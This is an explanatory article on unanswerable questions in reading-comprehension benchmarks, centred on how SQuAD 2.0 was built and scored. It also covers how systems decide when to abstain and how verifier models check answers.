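# Unanswerable Questions, Ambiguous Questions and Conflicting Sources in Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks

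## Reading comprehension tests and questions the passage does not answer

A reading-comprehension benchmark gives a computer system a passage of text and a question about it, and a scoring program compares the system's answer with answers that people have given. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) define the task this way in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* and justify it by postulating that anyone or anything that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a text understands the text.

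Programs that attempt reading comprehension date back to the 1970s. Collections of questions large enough to train a neural network appeared only around 2015, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, and most were built on the assumption that the passage always contains the answer. SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark released in 2018, dropped that assumption. Many later benchmarks also include questions that the passage does not answer. The correct response to these is to abstain, meaning to give no answer.

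### Spans, reference answers and scores

Most of these benchmarks follow the design of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each paragraph they saw from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 questions. Every answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity". A reader has to find the phrase and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

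The span a person highlighted is the reference answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more reference answers from other workers for each question set aside for testing, so that a system's score would depend less on one person's choice of words.

An example shows how the scoring works. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, includes a passage from Wikipedia's article on the Endangered Species Act. The passage lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty that protected right and gray whales from hunters, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It ends with the remark that these later laws cost society little and that "little opposition was raised". Suppose the question is which act dates from 1940, the reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", and a system responds "Eagle Protection Act".

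Exact match is 1 if the response is identical to one of the reference answers, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0, because a word is missing. F1 measures how far the words overlap, whatever their order. It combines precision, the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response:

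F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three words of the response occur in the reference, so precision is 3/3. The response contains three of the reference's four words, so recall is 3/4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words because careful people mark the edges of an answer differently. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' on the original SQuAD, exact match was only 77.0% while F1 was 86.8%, and most of the mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". F1 can also give credit to wrong answers. A system that answered "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" to the question about 1940 would have named the wrong law but still earned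 an F1 of 0.25 for the word "Act". Both scores compare the system's answer with reference answers and ignore the passage, so a system that finds the right span by a faulty method still gets full credit.

### What a guaranteed answer lets a system skip

Systems can often answer questions correctly by using a shortcut that takes little understanding of the passage. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, then lists examples with their dates. Recognizing that the church is an instance of this building activity takes some understanding. But since the question begins with "When", a system can simply look for a time expression near the words "St. Kazimierz Church" and return the correct answer, "1688-1692".

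Weissenborn and colleagues designed a simple system, FastQA, around this rule of matching type and context. Its F1 of 77.1 on SQuAD was within a point of the best rival single system on the public ranking at the end of 2016. When they checked its output by hand, 44 of 50 correct answers fit the rule. This is only suggestive, since a system that understood the text would also have given those answers. The errors are better evidence, because about 35 of 55 were what one would expect from simply applying the rule.

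Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested the weakness directly. They changed the names, numbers or adjectives in a question and invented an answer of the same type as the real one. They then combined the two into a statement, had crowdworkers correct its grammar, and added it to the end of the passage. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This does not answer the question, yet a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst of several added sentences for each question, but only to 89.2% with one chosen at random.

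Rajpurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that one root cause of both findings is the guarantee that the passage contains an answer. With that guarantee, a system only has to pick the span most closely related to the question, without checking whether the text supports it as an answer. Gardner and colleagues attribute most shortcuts (surface patterns that lead to the right output without any understanding of the text) to the same guarantee. They point out that choosing a span is in effect a multiple-choice question with about a hundred options, and often far fewer. If a question begins "What year" and the passage contains only one year, a system can answer correctly without using the rest of the question.

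Neither experiment compared systems trained with and without the guarantee, so they do not show that it is the cause. The argument is mainly logical. When every question has an answer, a system that only ranks possible answers can get the same score as one that checks whether the passage supports them.

### Answerability relates a question to a passage

Questions without an answer show the difference between the two. The conservation passage says that the 1937 treaty prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales, but it does not give the treaty's name. If the question asks for that name, a system that only ranks spans will look for the name of a legal measure near "1937" and may well return "Bald Eagle Protection Act". This is a plausible answer, meaning a span that is of the type the question asks for but is wrong.

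Whether a question is answerable depends on the passage it is paired with. A question is unanswerable if the given passage does not supply its answer, whether or not an answer exists elsewhere. For example, if a passage describes a treaty without naming it, adding a sentence that gives the name makes the question "What was the treaty called?" answerable without any change to its wording.

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) found that one dataset paired a Japanese question about Vincent Lombardi's age at death with an article about a voice actor. The question is unanswerable from that article, but the Japanese Wikipedia article on Vince Lombardi gives the answer as 57.

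A reader's outside knowledge does not count either. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions a country Trump visited, paired with a question about how many people live there. A well-informed reader could answer, but not from the passage, and they consider such a question a poor test of reading comprehension. An answer can also be true without being supported by the text. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, discuss the question of who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*. The answer, Ted Danson, is correct, but it comes from a sentence in which Danson's character only introduces a newcomer to a heaven-like utopia, and nobody could learn from that sentence that he is the villain.

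People do not always agree on whether a passage answers a question. In the original SQuAD, where every question was supposed to have an answer, 2.6% of the development and test questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of the additional workers.

### Entailed, contradicted or neutral

The technical term for the support that an answer needs is textual entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement is definitely true given the text. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the three possible relations to crowdworkers, who saw the caption of a photograph and wrote new captions for it. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, it entails "There are animals outdoors", which is definitely true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the relation is neutral.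 "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, so the original caption contradicts it.

Applying this to reading comprehension requires first turning the question into a statement, a step that Chen and colleagues automated. Their program joins the question and a candidate answer into a sentence, and a second program decides whether the passage entails it. For example, the question "What naval base fell to the Normans?" and the candidate "Dyrrachium" become the statement that the naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans. The relevant sentence of the passage states that Dyrrachium fell to the Byzantines and does not mention the Normans, so the candidate fails.

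A model trained only on general sentence pairs, with no examples from SQuAD 2.0, rejected 78.5% of the candidate answers to that benchmark's unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to its answerable ones. This is a good result for a model not trained on the benchmark, and it supports the idea that answerability and entailment are closely related, though the model was wrong about one time in five. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still includes the technique among the ways to check the answers of today's language models.

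In that experiment, "neutral" and "contradicted" both counted as rejection. A benchmark with a single no-answer label, used for every case in which the system should abstain, merges them in the same way. For example, if a question about the conservation passage asks which laws faced significant opposition, the plausible answer is "later laws". The passage contradicts the resulting statement, since those laws met with little opposition. If a question asks who negotiated the whaling treaty, any name produces a neutral statement, because the passage doesn't give that information. A person could correct the asker in the first case, but could only answer "it doesn't say" in the second.

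A question is unanswerable from a passage when no candidate answer yields a statement the passage entails. The question itself cannot be classed as contradicted or neutral, because entailment holds between a passage and a statement, and the statement changes with the candidate answer. If the answer to the question about the 1937 treaty is an invented name, the resulting statement is neutral. If the answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", most readers will see a contradiction, since they take the treaty and the act to be separate things with separate dates.

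The line between contradiction and neutral is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two statements, one that a boat sank in the Pacific and one that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. When they had several people label the same pairs, agreement was lowest for neutral, at 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

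### Who is asking

Why a passage lacks an answer depends a good deal on who wrote the question and what that person had seen. In their survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) consider the distinction between probing and information-seeking questions the most fundamental one among question-answering datasets. Probing questions come from people who already know the answer and want to test someone or something else. In reading comprehension, these people have usually read the passage, as SQuAD's question writers had. Information-seeking questions come from people who want to know the answer.

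*Natural Questions* uses queries that people had typed into Google. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) instead had people write questions in eleven languages. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked whatever it made them curious about. An opening about apples, for example, might lead to a question about the disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search then selected an article for each question, and another person looked for the answer in it.

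Askers who had seen more of the text produced fewer unanswerable questions. Someone who can see the passage has little reason to ask about what is not in it. The figures below for CoQA and QuAC, two datasets of conversations about a text, come from *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021). The figure for NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, is from Rajpurkar and colleagues' 2018 paper, and the last two figures are from Asai and Choi.

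| Dataset | What the asker had seen | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | the whole passage | 1.3% |
| NewsQA | a summary of the article | 9.5% |
| QuAC | a short snippet | about 20% |
| Natural Questions | no set text (search queries) | 50.1% |
| TyDi QA | the first 100 characters of an article | 59.9% |

The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways too. For instance, annotators in Natural Questions and TyDi QA also chose "unanswerable" when the answer was spread over several paragraphs.

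Large sets of unanswerable probing questions exist only because somebody commissioned them. Their writers start from the passage and change a detail, such as a date or a name, so that the text no longer supports an answer. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018), based on a hand inspection of 50 passages from each dataset, reports that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 tend to simulate a confused asker, while those in QuAC mostly reflect missing information.

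Information-seeking questions can be unanswerable without anyone intending it. The search may have returned an unhelpful article, which was the main problem in Asai and Choi's sample from TyDi QA. The question may also be too vague to have one answer, as with 38% of their unanswerable examples from Natural Questions. People who do not yet know the answer can easily ask a vague question. Clark and colleagues cite "What is sugar made from?", which could be a request for a chemical formula or the name of a plant.

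The wording of a question often does not reveal whether it was written as a test or asked by someone who wanted the answer. Rogers and colleagues cite a SQuAD question about which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, which a prospective student could also have typed into a search engine. Abstaining is all the test requires when a question was written to have no answer in the passage, but when the query is real, it may be correct about the passage and still leave the asker without an answer that is easy to find. Asai and Choi searched for answers to factual questions from Natural Questions whose assigned article did not help. About three quarters of the answers they list were on websites outside Wikipedia, and most of the rest were in a different Wikipedia article.

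## How SQuAD 2.0 was built

When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang began work on SQuAD 2.0, researchers already had several ways of obtaining questions that a passage does not answer. The three reviewed these methods in their 2018 paper and found that most gave either too few unanswerable questions or ones that a system could spot without reading the passage closely.

### Earlier sources of unanswerable questions

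The cheapest method was distant supervision, in which a program labels text by matching it against a database of facts, so nobody has to read it. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) used it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train a system that fills in missing facts about people and things. They matched facts from Wikidata, a public database, with Wikipedia sentences that stated them. Crowdworkers then wrote question templates such as "Who is x married to?" After being checked, the templates covered 120 kinds of fact. They cost about $1,250 and produced more than 30 million examples.

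To make unanswerable questions, Levy and colleagues combined a question about a person with a sentence that states a different fact about that person. For example, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence that describes Merkel as a German politician and Chancellor. A system can abstain here simply because the sentence names nobody else.

Rajpurkar and colleagues report that 65% of these unanswerable questions had no plausible answer, but the figure comes from a small sample. Levy and colleagues made over 2 million such questions and inspected 40, of which 14 were paired with a sentence containing a wrong answer of the right type. Such answers make a question harder, as when a question about John McCain's wife is paired with a sentence saying that McCain chose Sarah Palin as a running mate.

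Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, paired SQuAD's questions with other paragraphs from the same article. They wanted a system that could read several paragraphs and return the answer with the highest confidence score. Systems trained only on paragraphs that contained an answer did this badly. For the question "Who was Warsz?", one such system gave the correct answer, "nobleman", a lower score than "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", a name from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw.

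Clark and Gardner ranked each article's paragraphs by how many words they shared with the question, giving more weight to rare words. They trained their system on the top four, whether or not these contained the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that paragraphs chosen this way often had little to do with the question, because each article had few paragraphs to choose from. The method can also label a paragraph as lacking the answer when it gives the answer in different words.

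Nakanishi, Kobayashi and Hayashi (2018), in *Answerable or Not*, tested how easily unanswerable questions can be detected when they are made by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph. They paired each SQuAD question with a neighboring paragraph and removed 1,825 questions whose answer also appeared there. They then trained simple classifiers that used only the similarity in wording between question and paragraph. Without looking for an answer, the classifiers correctly labeled questions as answerable or unanswerable about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

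*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) got its unanswerable questions from crowdworkers who had seen only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. Other workers, who had the full article, agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer in it and could not agree on an answer for another 4.5%. Trischler and colleagues left both groups out of their experiments. At a rate of 9.5%, a dataset with 50,000 unanswerable questions would need more than half a million questions in all. Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that some of the 9.5% did have an answer and that others asked for something a span could not provide, such as a summary.

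The remaining method uses rules to edit an answerable question. Jia and Liang had written such rules as the first step in making their misleading sentences. Their program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. It turns "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A passage about ABC is unlikely to answer the new question, but it is still on the same topic and names a division that a careless reader could give as the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues criticized the method's lack of variety, since every question results from the same few kinds of swap.

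A few other datasets also had unanswerable questions. WikiQA, which pairs search queries with Wikipedia sentences, has only 3,047 questions in total. Some multiple-choice tests include "none of the above", but people who ask a real system a question rarely give it a list of options.

### Relevance and a plausible answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew two requirements from this review. Each is meant to block a particular shortcut.

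An unanswerable question has to appear relevant to the topic of the passage. Otherwise a system can abstain whenever the question shares few words with the passage, which is roughly what Nakanishi and colleagues' classifiers did.

The passage also has to contain a plausible answer. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?", the passage should mention some company. Otherwise, a system can abstain without checking any founding dates. A system that relies on matching type and context, the rule behind the FastQA system of Weissenborn and colleagues, is likely to wrongly choose the plausible answer.

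The question about the name of the 1937 whaling treaty meets both requirements, with "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as its plausible answer. But neither requirement rules out wording that hints a question is unanswerable. If question writers often add "never" to make a question unanswerable, a system can learn to abstain when the word appears.

### Writing the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired workers through Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform. Each task covered a whole article from SQuAD 1.1, the version of the original dataset then in use, with its passages unchanged. For every paragraph, the worker wrote up to five questions that were impossible to answer from the paragraph alone but referred to people, places or things in it. After writing each question, the worker highlighted a phrase in the paragraph that was a plausible answer.

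Workers also saw the paragraph's existing SQuAD 1.1 questions, which were meant to inspire them and make the new questions resemble the old ones. Workers also received instructions on how to edit the existing questions. In the tutorial, the passage explains decentralization and quotes the United Nations Development Programme, which calls it "a way of life and a state of mind". One existing question is "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" The tutorial replaces the organization with "the local government", which the passage mentions but does not quote, and highlights the Programme's description as the plausible answer.

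Workers earned $10.50 an hour, and the recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph. At that pace, a worker who wrote all five questions earned about 25 cents per question.

Some workers had trouble understanding the task and gave up partway through an article. To filter out their questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed a worker's questions on an article if the worker had written 25 or fewer for it. They applied the same filter to the answerable questions from SQuAD 1.1, which removed 778 of them from the training set. The paper describes no other check on individual questions before they entered the dataset.

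SQuAD 2.0 combines 53,775 new questions with those from the original SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues first published it as SQuADRUn, and it became SQuAD 2.0 on the official leaderboard. Systems are trained on the training set, adjusted using the development set, and given a final score on the test set.

| Part | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 86,821 | 43,498 | 130,319 | 442 |
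| Development | 5,928 | 5,945 | 11,873 | 35 |
| Test | 4,530 | 4,332 | 8,862 | 28 |

One in three questions in the training set is unanswerable, compared with about half in the development and test sets. The proportions differ because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed articles without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but kept them in the training set, where only 285 of the 442 articles have any unanswerable questions.

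### What makes the questions unanswerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues picked 100 unanswerable questions at random from the development set and sorted them by hand to see what the workers had produced.

| Type | Share | What the passage states | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies have decided to outsource high-risk preparations. | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
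| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread. | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | The Third Assessment Report projected 9–88 cm. | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels. | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
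| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city until the war ended. | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
| Other cases where the passage implies no answer | 24% | Researchers concluded in 2011 that a variant of Y. pestis caused the Black Death. | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

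Mutual exclusion means that the question contains a word or phrase that contradicts the passage. BSkyB's offer had a condition, so it was not unconditional. In the Jacksonville example, nothing in the passage meets the condition "for good", because the troops came back.

The first three types make up half of the sample, and changing a word or two is enough to produce any of them. This may reflect the instructions, since the tutorial's example swaps one name for another. Jia and Liang's rules can make only the antonyms and the swaps of names and numbers, which together account for 41% of the sample, so the workers' questions are more varied. With a sample of 100, each share could easily be off by several points.

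*A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* sorts 230 of the unanswerable questions by what is wrong with them rather than by how a writer might have made them. Of these, 21.3% are nonsense built from names in the passage or invented ones, such as a question about a mathematical problem being "NQ-complete". No text could answer them. Another 21.3% have a false presupposition, meaning they take something untrue for granted. For example, one question asks "When is the correlation positive?" about a passage in which the correlation is strictly negative.

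Another 16.1% ask for the opposite of what the passage says, such as who did not cause the end of the Holy Roman Empire. A further 13.5% ask about something the passage mentions but is not about, such as earthquakes in all of California when the article covers only Southern California. Only 16.1% ask for information that a reader could reasonably expect to find in the passage but that is missing, such as January's record high in an article about extreme temperatures.

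The same analysis classified 10.9% of the questions as answerable, compared with 7% in the original paper. The two figures are compatible, given how small the samples are. If the training questions are labeled about as reliably as those in the development set, then at either rate a few thousand of the 53,775 questions are probably mislabeled.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every type of unanswerable question in the original table is a form of invalid premise. This fits the question about the decline of rainforests, which assumes a decline when the passage describes a spread. It does not fit "Who discovered Y. pestis?" very well, because that question assumes only that somebody discovered the bacterium, which is true, and the passage doesn't identify the discoverer.

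Editing existing questions also produced some that make little sense. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0 along with samples from two other reading datasets, and found problems with up to 30% of the examples. Most of these questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. They also report that the way workers wrote unanswerable questions often made them highly ambiguous or even nonsensical. One example is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which they traced to a worker changing "is" to "isn't" in a SQuAD question. A system should abstain on this question, but it is hard to say what abstaining shows about its reading.

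### How people and the systems of 2018 scored

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired more workers to answer all the questions in the development and test sets. These workers saw each paragraph's answerable and unanswerable questions in mixed order, knowing that every paragraph would have some of both. They either highlighted an answer to each question or marked it as unanswerable, with a recommended time of one minute per question. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 responses per question and took the most common one, choosing an answer over "unanswerable" in a tie. By this measure, humans reached an F1 of 89.5 on the test set.

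The three systems in the comparison came from earlier work on unanswerable questions. Levy and colleagues designed BiDAF-No-Answer, and Clark and Gardner designed DocQA. The third system was DocQA with ELMo, which represents each word in the context of its sentence. All three systems estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain if it exceeds a threshold. The table gives their F1 scores in 2018, next to the results of the same designs on SQuAD 1.1.

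| | SQuAD 1.1 test | SQuAD 2.0 test |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The best system was 5.4 points behind humans on SQuAD 1.1 and 23.2 points behind on SQuAD 2.0, where its score was closer to the 48.9 that a system would get by abstaining on every question than to the human score. DocQA's lead over BiDAF-No-Answer also shrank from 3.7 points to 0.2, so being better at finding answers helped little in recognizing when there was none.

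The two human scores are not quite comparable. The SQuAD 1.1 score measures a single person's answers, while the SQuAD 2.0 score comes from a vote, which evens out individual mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the older score is therefore probably too low. This means the gap between human and model on SQuAD 1.1 was probably larger than 5.4 points, but it would have to be several times larger to match the gap on SQuAD 2.0.

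### Comparison with automatically made questions

Unanswerable questions of any kind might have lowered scores as much as the new ones in SQuAD 2.0, so Rajpurkar and colleagues tested whether it was worth paying people to write them. They made two alternative datasets. One added questions paired with other paragraphs by word overlap, following Clark and Gardner's method, and the other added questions edited by Jia and Liang's rules. They retrained all three systems on each dataset, taking the unanswerable training questions from the same 285 articles. They then measured F1 on development sets with the same articles and answerable questions, and similar numbers of unanswerable ones.

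| | Paired by word overlap | Edited by rule | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 15.4 points below the best score on data whose unanswerable questions were made by word-overlap pairing, and 22 points below the best on data that used rule-based edits. Wrong labels explain only a small part of these gaps. If 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable do have an answer, and half the questions carry that label, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points.

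The rule-based questions were the easiest, even though they tend to be relevant and to leave a plausible answer in the passage. Meeting these two requirements is therefore not enough to make unanswerable questions hard for a system that has trained on similar ones. This is probably because the rule-based questions lack variety, so a system that has seen thousands made by the same few rules can learn to recognize them. Rajpurkar and colleagues make a related point about Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, which no longer easily fool systems that have trained on examples of them. The workers' questions remained difficult even for systems that had trained on tens of thousands of similar ones.

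Questions that are too easy for a test can still be useful for training. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) describes how to make training questions by swapping antonyms and names in answerable ones. A system trained with these questions scored 1.6 F1 points higher on SQuAD 2.0 than one trained with questions from the best previous automatic method, which was more complex. Human judges also found the swap-based questions more readable and more closely related to the passage.

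### Whether the plausible answers misled the systems

When a system answered an unanswerable question in the development set, Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared its wrong answer with the plausible answer that the question's writer had highlighted. The two were identical in 48.6% of cases for BiDAF-No-Answer, 55.0% for DocQA and 54.9% for DocQA with ELMo. When people wrongly gave an answer, it was the highlighted one 46.4% of the time. Many of the other wrong answers overlapped with the highlighted phrase, as the average F1 between wrong and highlighted answers was 60 to 70.

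Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude that the plausible answers work as distractors. The figures do show that the writers were good at predicting which phrase a reader would wrongly choose. But a short paragraph may contain only one or two phrases of the right type, so a system that gives an answer is likely to choose the highlighted one. Showing that a plausible answer makes a system less likely to abstain would require comparing unanswerable questions that have such an answer with ones that do not. Levy and colleagues had already made this comparison. Their system wrongly answered 2 of the 14 questions whose sentence contained an answer of the right type, and 1 of the 26 whose sentence did not. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only three errors.

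## How systems decide to abstain and how abstention is scored

The three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when it exceeds a threshold. Later designs differ mainly in how they estimate this probability. The best threshold depends on how the benchmark scores abstention.

### From span scores to a decision

To answer the question about the name of the 1937 whaling treaty, a typical system turns each word of the passage into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context and its relation to the question. From these numbers it scores each word as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. It then scores every span by combining the start score of its first word with the end score of its last word.

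The systems of Levy and colleagues and of Clark and Gardner compute one more score, z, for the option that there is no answer. To turn the scores into probabilities, they raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total:

p = e^z / (e^z + the sum of e^s over all spans, where s is a span's score)

Suppose z is 2.0 and only three spans score high enough to matter: "Bald Eagle Protection Act", "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" and "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940". If each scores 1.5, p is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 4.48), or about 0.35. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the system wrongly answers with one of the three spans.

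Rajpurkar and colleagues tried different abstention thresholds for each system on the development set, kept the one with the highest F1, and used it on the test set. This worked slightly better than always choosing the most probable option.

A second method compares "no answer" with the best span alone. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a language model of the same name, uses a special marker at the beginning of the input for this. In training, the marker is the correct "span" for every unanswerable question. Its score is called the null score, and the system answers only if

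best span's score > null score + τ

where τ is a threshold, again chosen to give the highest F1 on the development set. In the whaling example, the best span scores 1.5 and the null score is 2.0, so with τ at 0 the system correctly abstains. The first method gave the opposite result from the same scores because it weighs "no answer" against all the spans together, and three versions of one wrong answer add up. BERT reached an F1 of 83.1 on the test set, 5.1 points above the previous best system. Most of that gain probably came from the language model, since the abstention rule is very simple.

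### Training a separate judge of answerability

Both methods make "no answer" compete with the spans. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) points out that because the probabilities must add up to 1, a system that is overconfident about a span underestimates the probability of "no answer". Several designs therefore estimate answerability separately.

One option is a joint classifier, a second output that labels the question answerable or unanswerable and shares most of the network with the part that finds answer spans. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0*, added one to an existing system. Training the two parts together raised F1 on the development set from 70.7 to 72.2, even without using the classifier's output. Abstaining whenever the classifier's probability exceeded 0.5 raised it to 72.7. Giving the classifier more weight in training raised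 its accuracy from 75.3% to 76.8% but added only 0.2 points to F1.

*U-Net* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2018) also trained everything as one model. One part selects an answer span, another learns to select a special position when there is no answer, and a classifier uses the proposed span to help judge whether the question is answerable. Removing the classifier lowered F1 by 5.5 points. The classifier was right 80.2% of the time when trained together with the span-finding parts, but only 67.1% when trained alone, so learning to locate answers apparently teaches a system much of what it needs to recognize unanswerable questions. The system found spans no better with the classifier than without it.

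Hu and colleagues instead used a second model, a verifier, to check the first model's answer. The first model, the reader, has to propose a span for every question, so they trained it on plausible answers to unanswerable questions as well as on correct answers. The verifier receives the question, the proposed answer and the one sentence that contains it, and estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. The system averages this estimate with the reader's and abstains if the average exceeds a tuned threshold. If the reader's estimate for the whaling question is 0.35 and the verifier's is 0.80, the average is about 0.58, so the system now abstains at a threshold of 0.5.

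With the verifier added to the basic version of the reader, the share of development questions on which the system abstained although there was an answer fell from 17% to 11.3%. The share it answered although there was no answer rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.8%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the verifier is better at recognizing answerable questions than unanswerable ones. But they also tuned the threshold to maximize F1, and moving a threshold reduces one of these errors while increasing the other, so the verifier may not be the only reason for the shift.

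Even their best system wrongly answered or wrongly abstained on 21.2% of the questions, compared with 6.5% on which it chose a wrong span. In a sample of 50 unanswerable questions that it got wrong, none depended on an added or removed negation and only four on an antonym, although these two types made up 29% of the sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues had sorted. A single word often shows that such a question is unanswerable, and a verifier that compares one sentence with the question is well placed to detect it.

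Stronger readers gain less from verification. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) tested another two-part design on BERT and two stronger models, ALBERT and ELECTRA. One part only judges whether the passage answers the question. The other finds the best span and compares its score with a null score, and the system combines the two results. The table gives F1 on the development set.

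| Reader | Verification by | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | Hu and colleagues | 64.8 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| DocQA with ELMo | Hu and colleagues | 67.6 | 70.7 | 3.1 |
| Hu and colleagues' reader | Hu and colleagues | 69.1 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| The same reader with ELMo | Hu and colleagues | 73.7 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| BERT | Zhang and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.5 | 0.8 |
| ALBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 90.2 | 90.9 | 0.7 |
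| ELECTRA | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.3 | 0.7 |

Some of the later gains come simply from using two models. Zhang and colleagues raised F1 to 90.6 by combining two ordinary ALBERT readers, and that rise accounts for more than half of the improvement.

Verification can correct a clear misreading. One passage describes Southern California as the third most populated megalopolis in the United States, after the Great Lakes and the Northeast. The question asks for the second and third most populated "after Southern California". The ordinary ALBERT reader named the two megalopolises that rank above it, while the system with verification abstained.

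### What the scoring rule rewards

SQuAD 2.0 gives a system 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for answering, under both exact match and F1. On an answerable question, an answer earns its usual score and abstaining earns 0.

This is why a program that always abstains scores 48.9 on the test set, while a system that never abstains can score points only on the 51.1% of questions that have an answer. If DocQA with ELMo never abstained and matched its SQuAD 1.1 score of 85.8 on those questions, it would score 0.511 × 85.8, or about 43.9, which is lower than the score for always abstaining. Even a perfect span finder that never abstained would score 51.1, only about two points higher than always abstaining.

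The best policy for a single question is to answer or abstain, whichever has the higher expected score. Let f be the expected F1 of the system's best span if the question has an answer.

- Abstaining earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p.
- Answering earns 0 if there is no answer and f on average if there is one, so its expected score is (1 − p)f.

The system should therefore abstain when p > (1 − p)f, which is the same as p > f / (1 + f).

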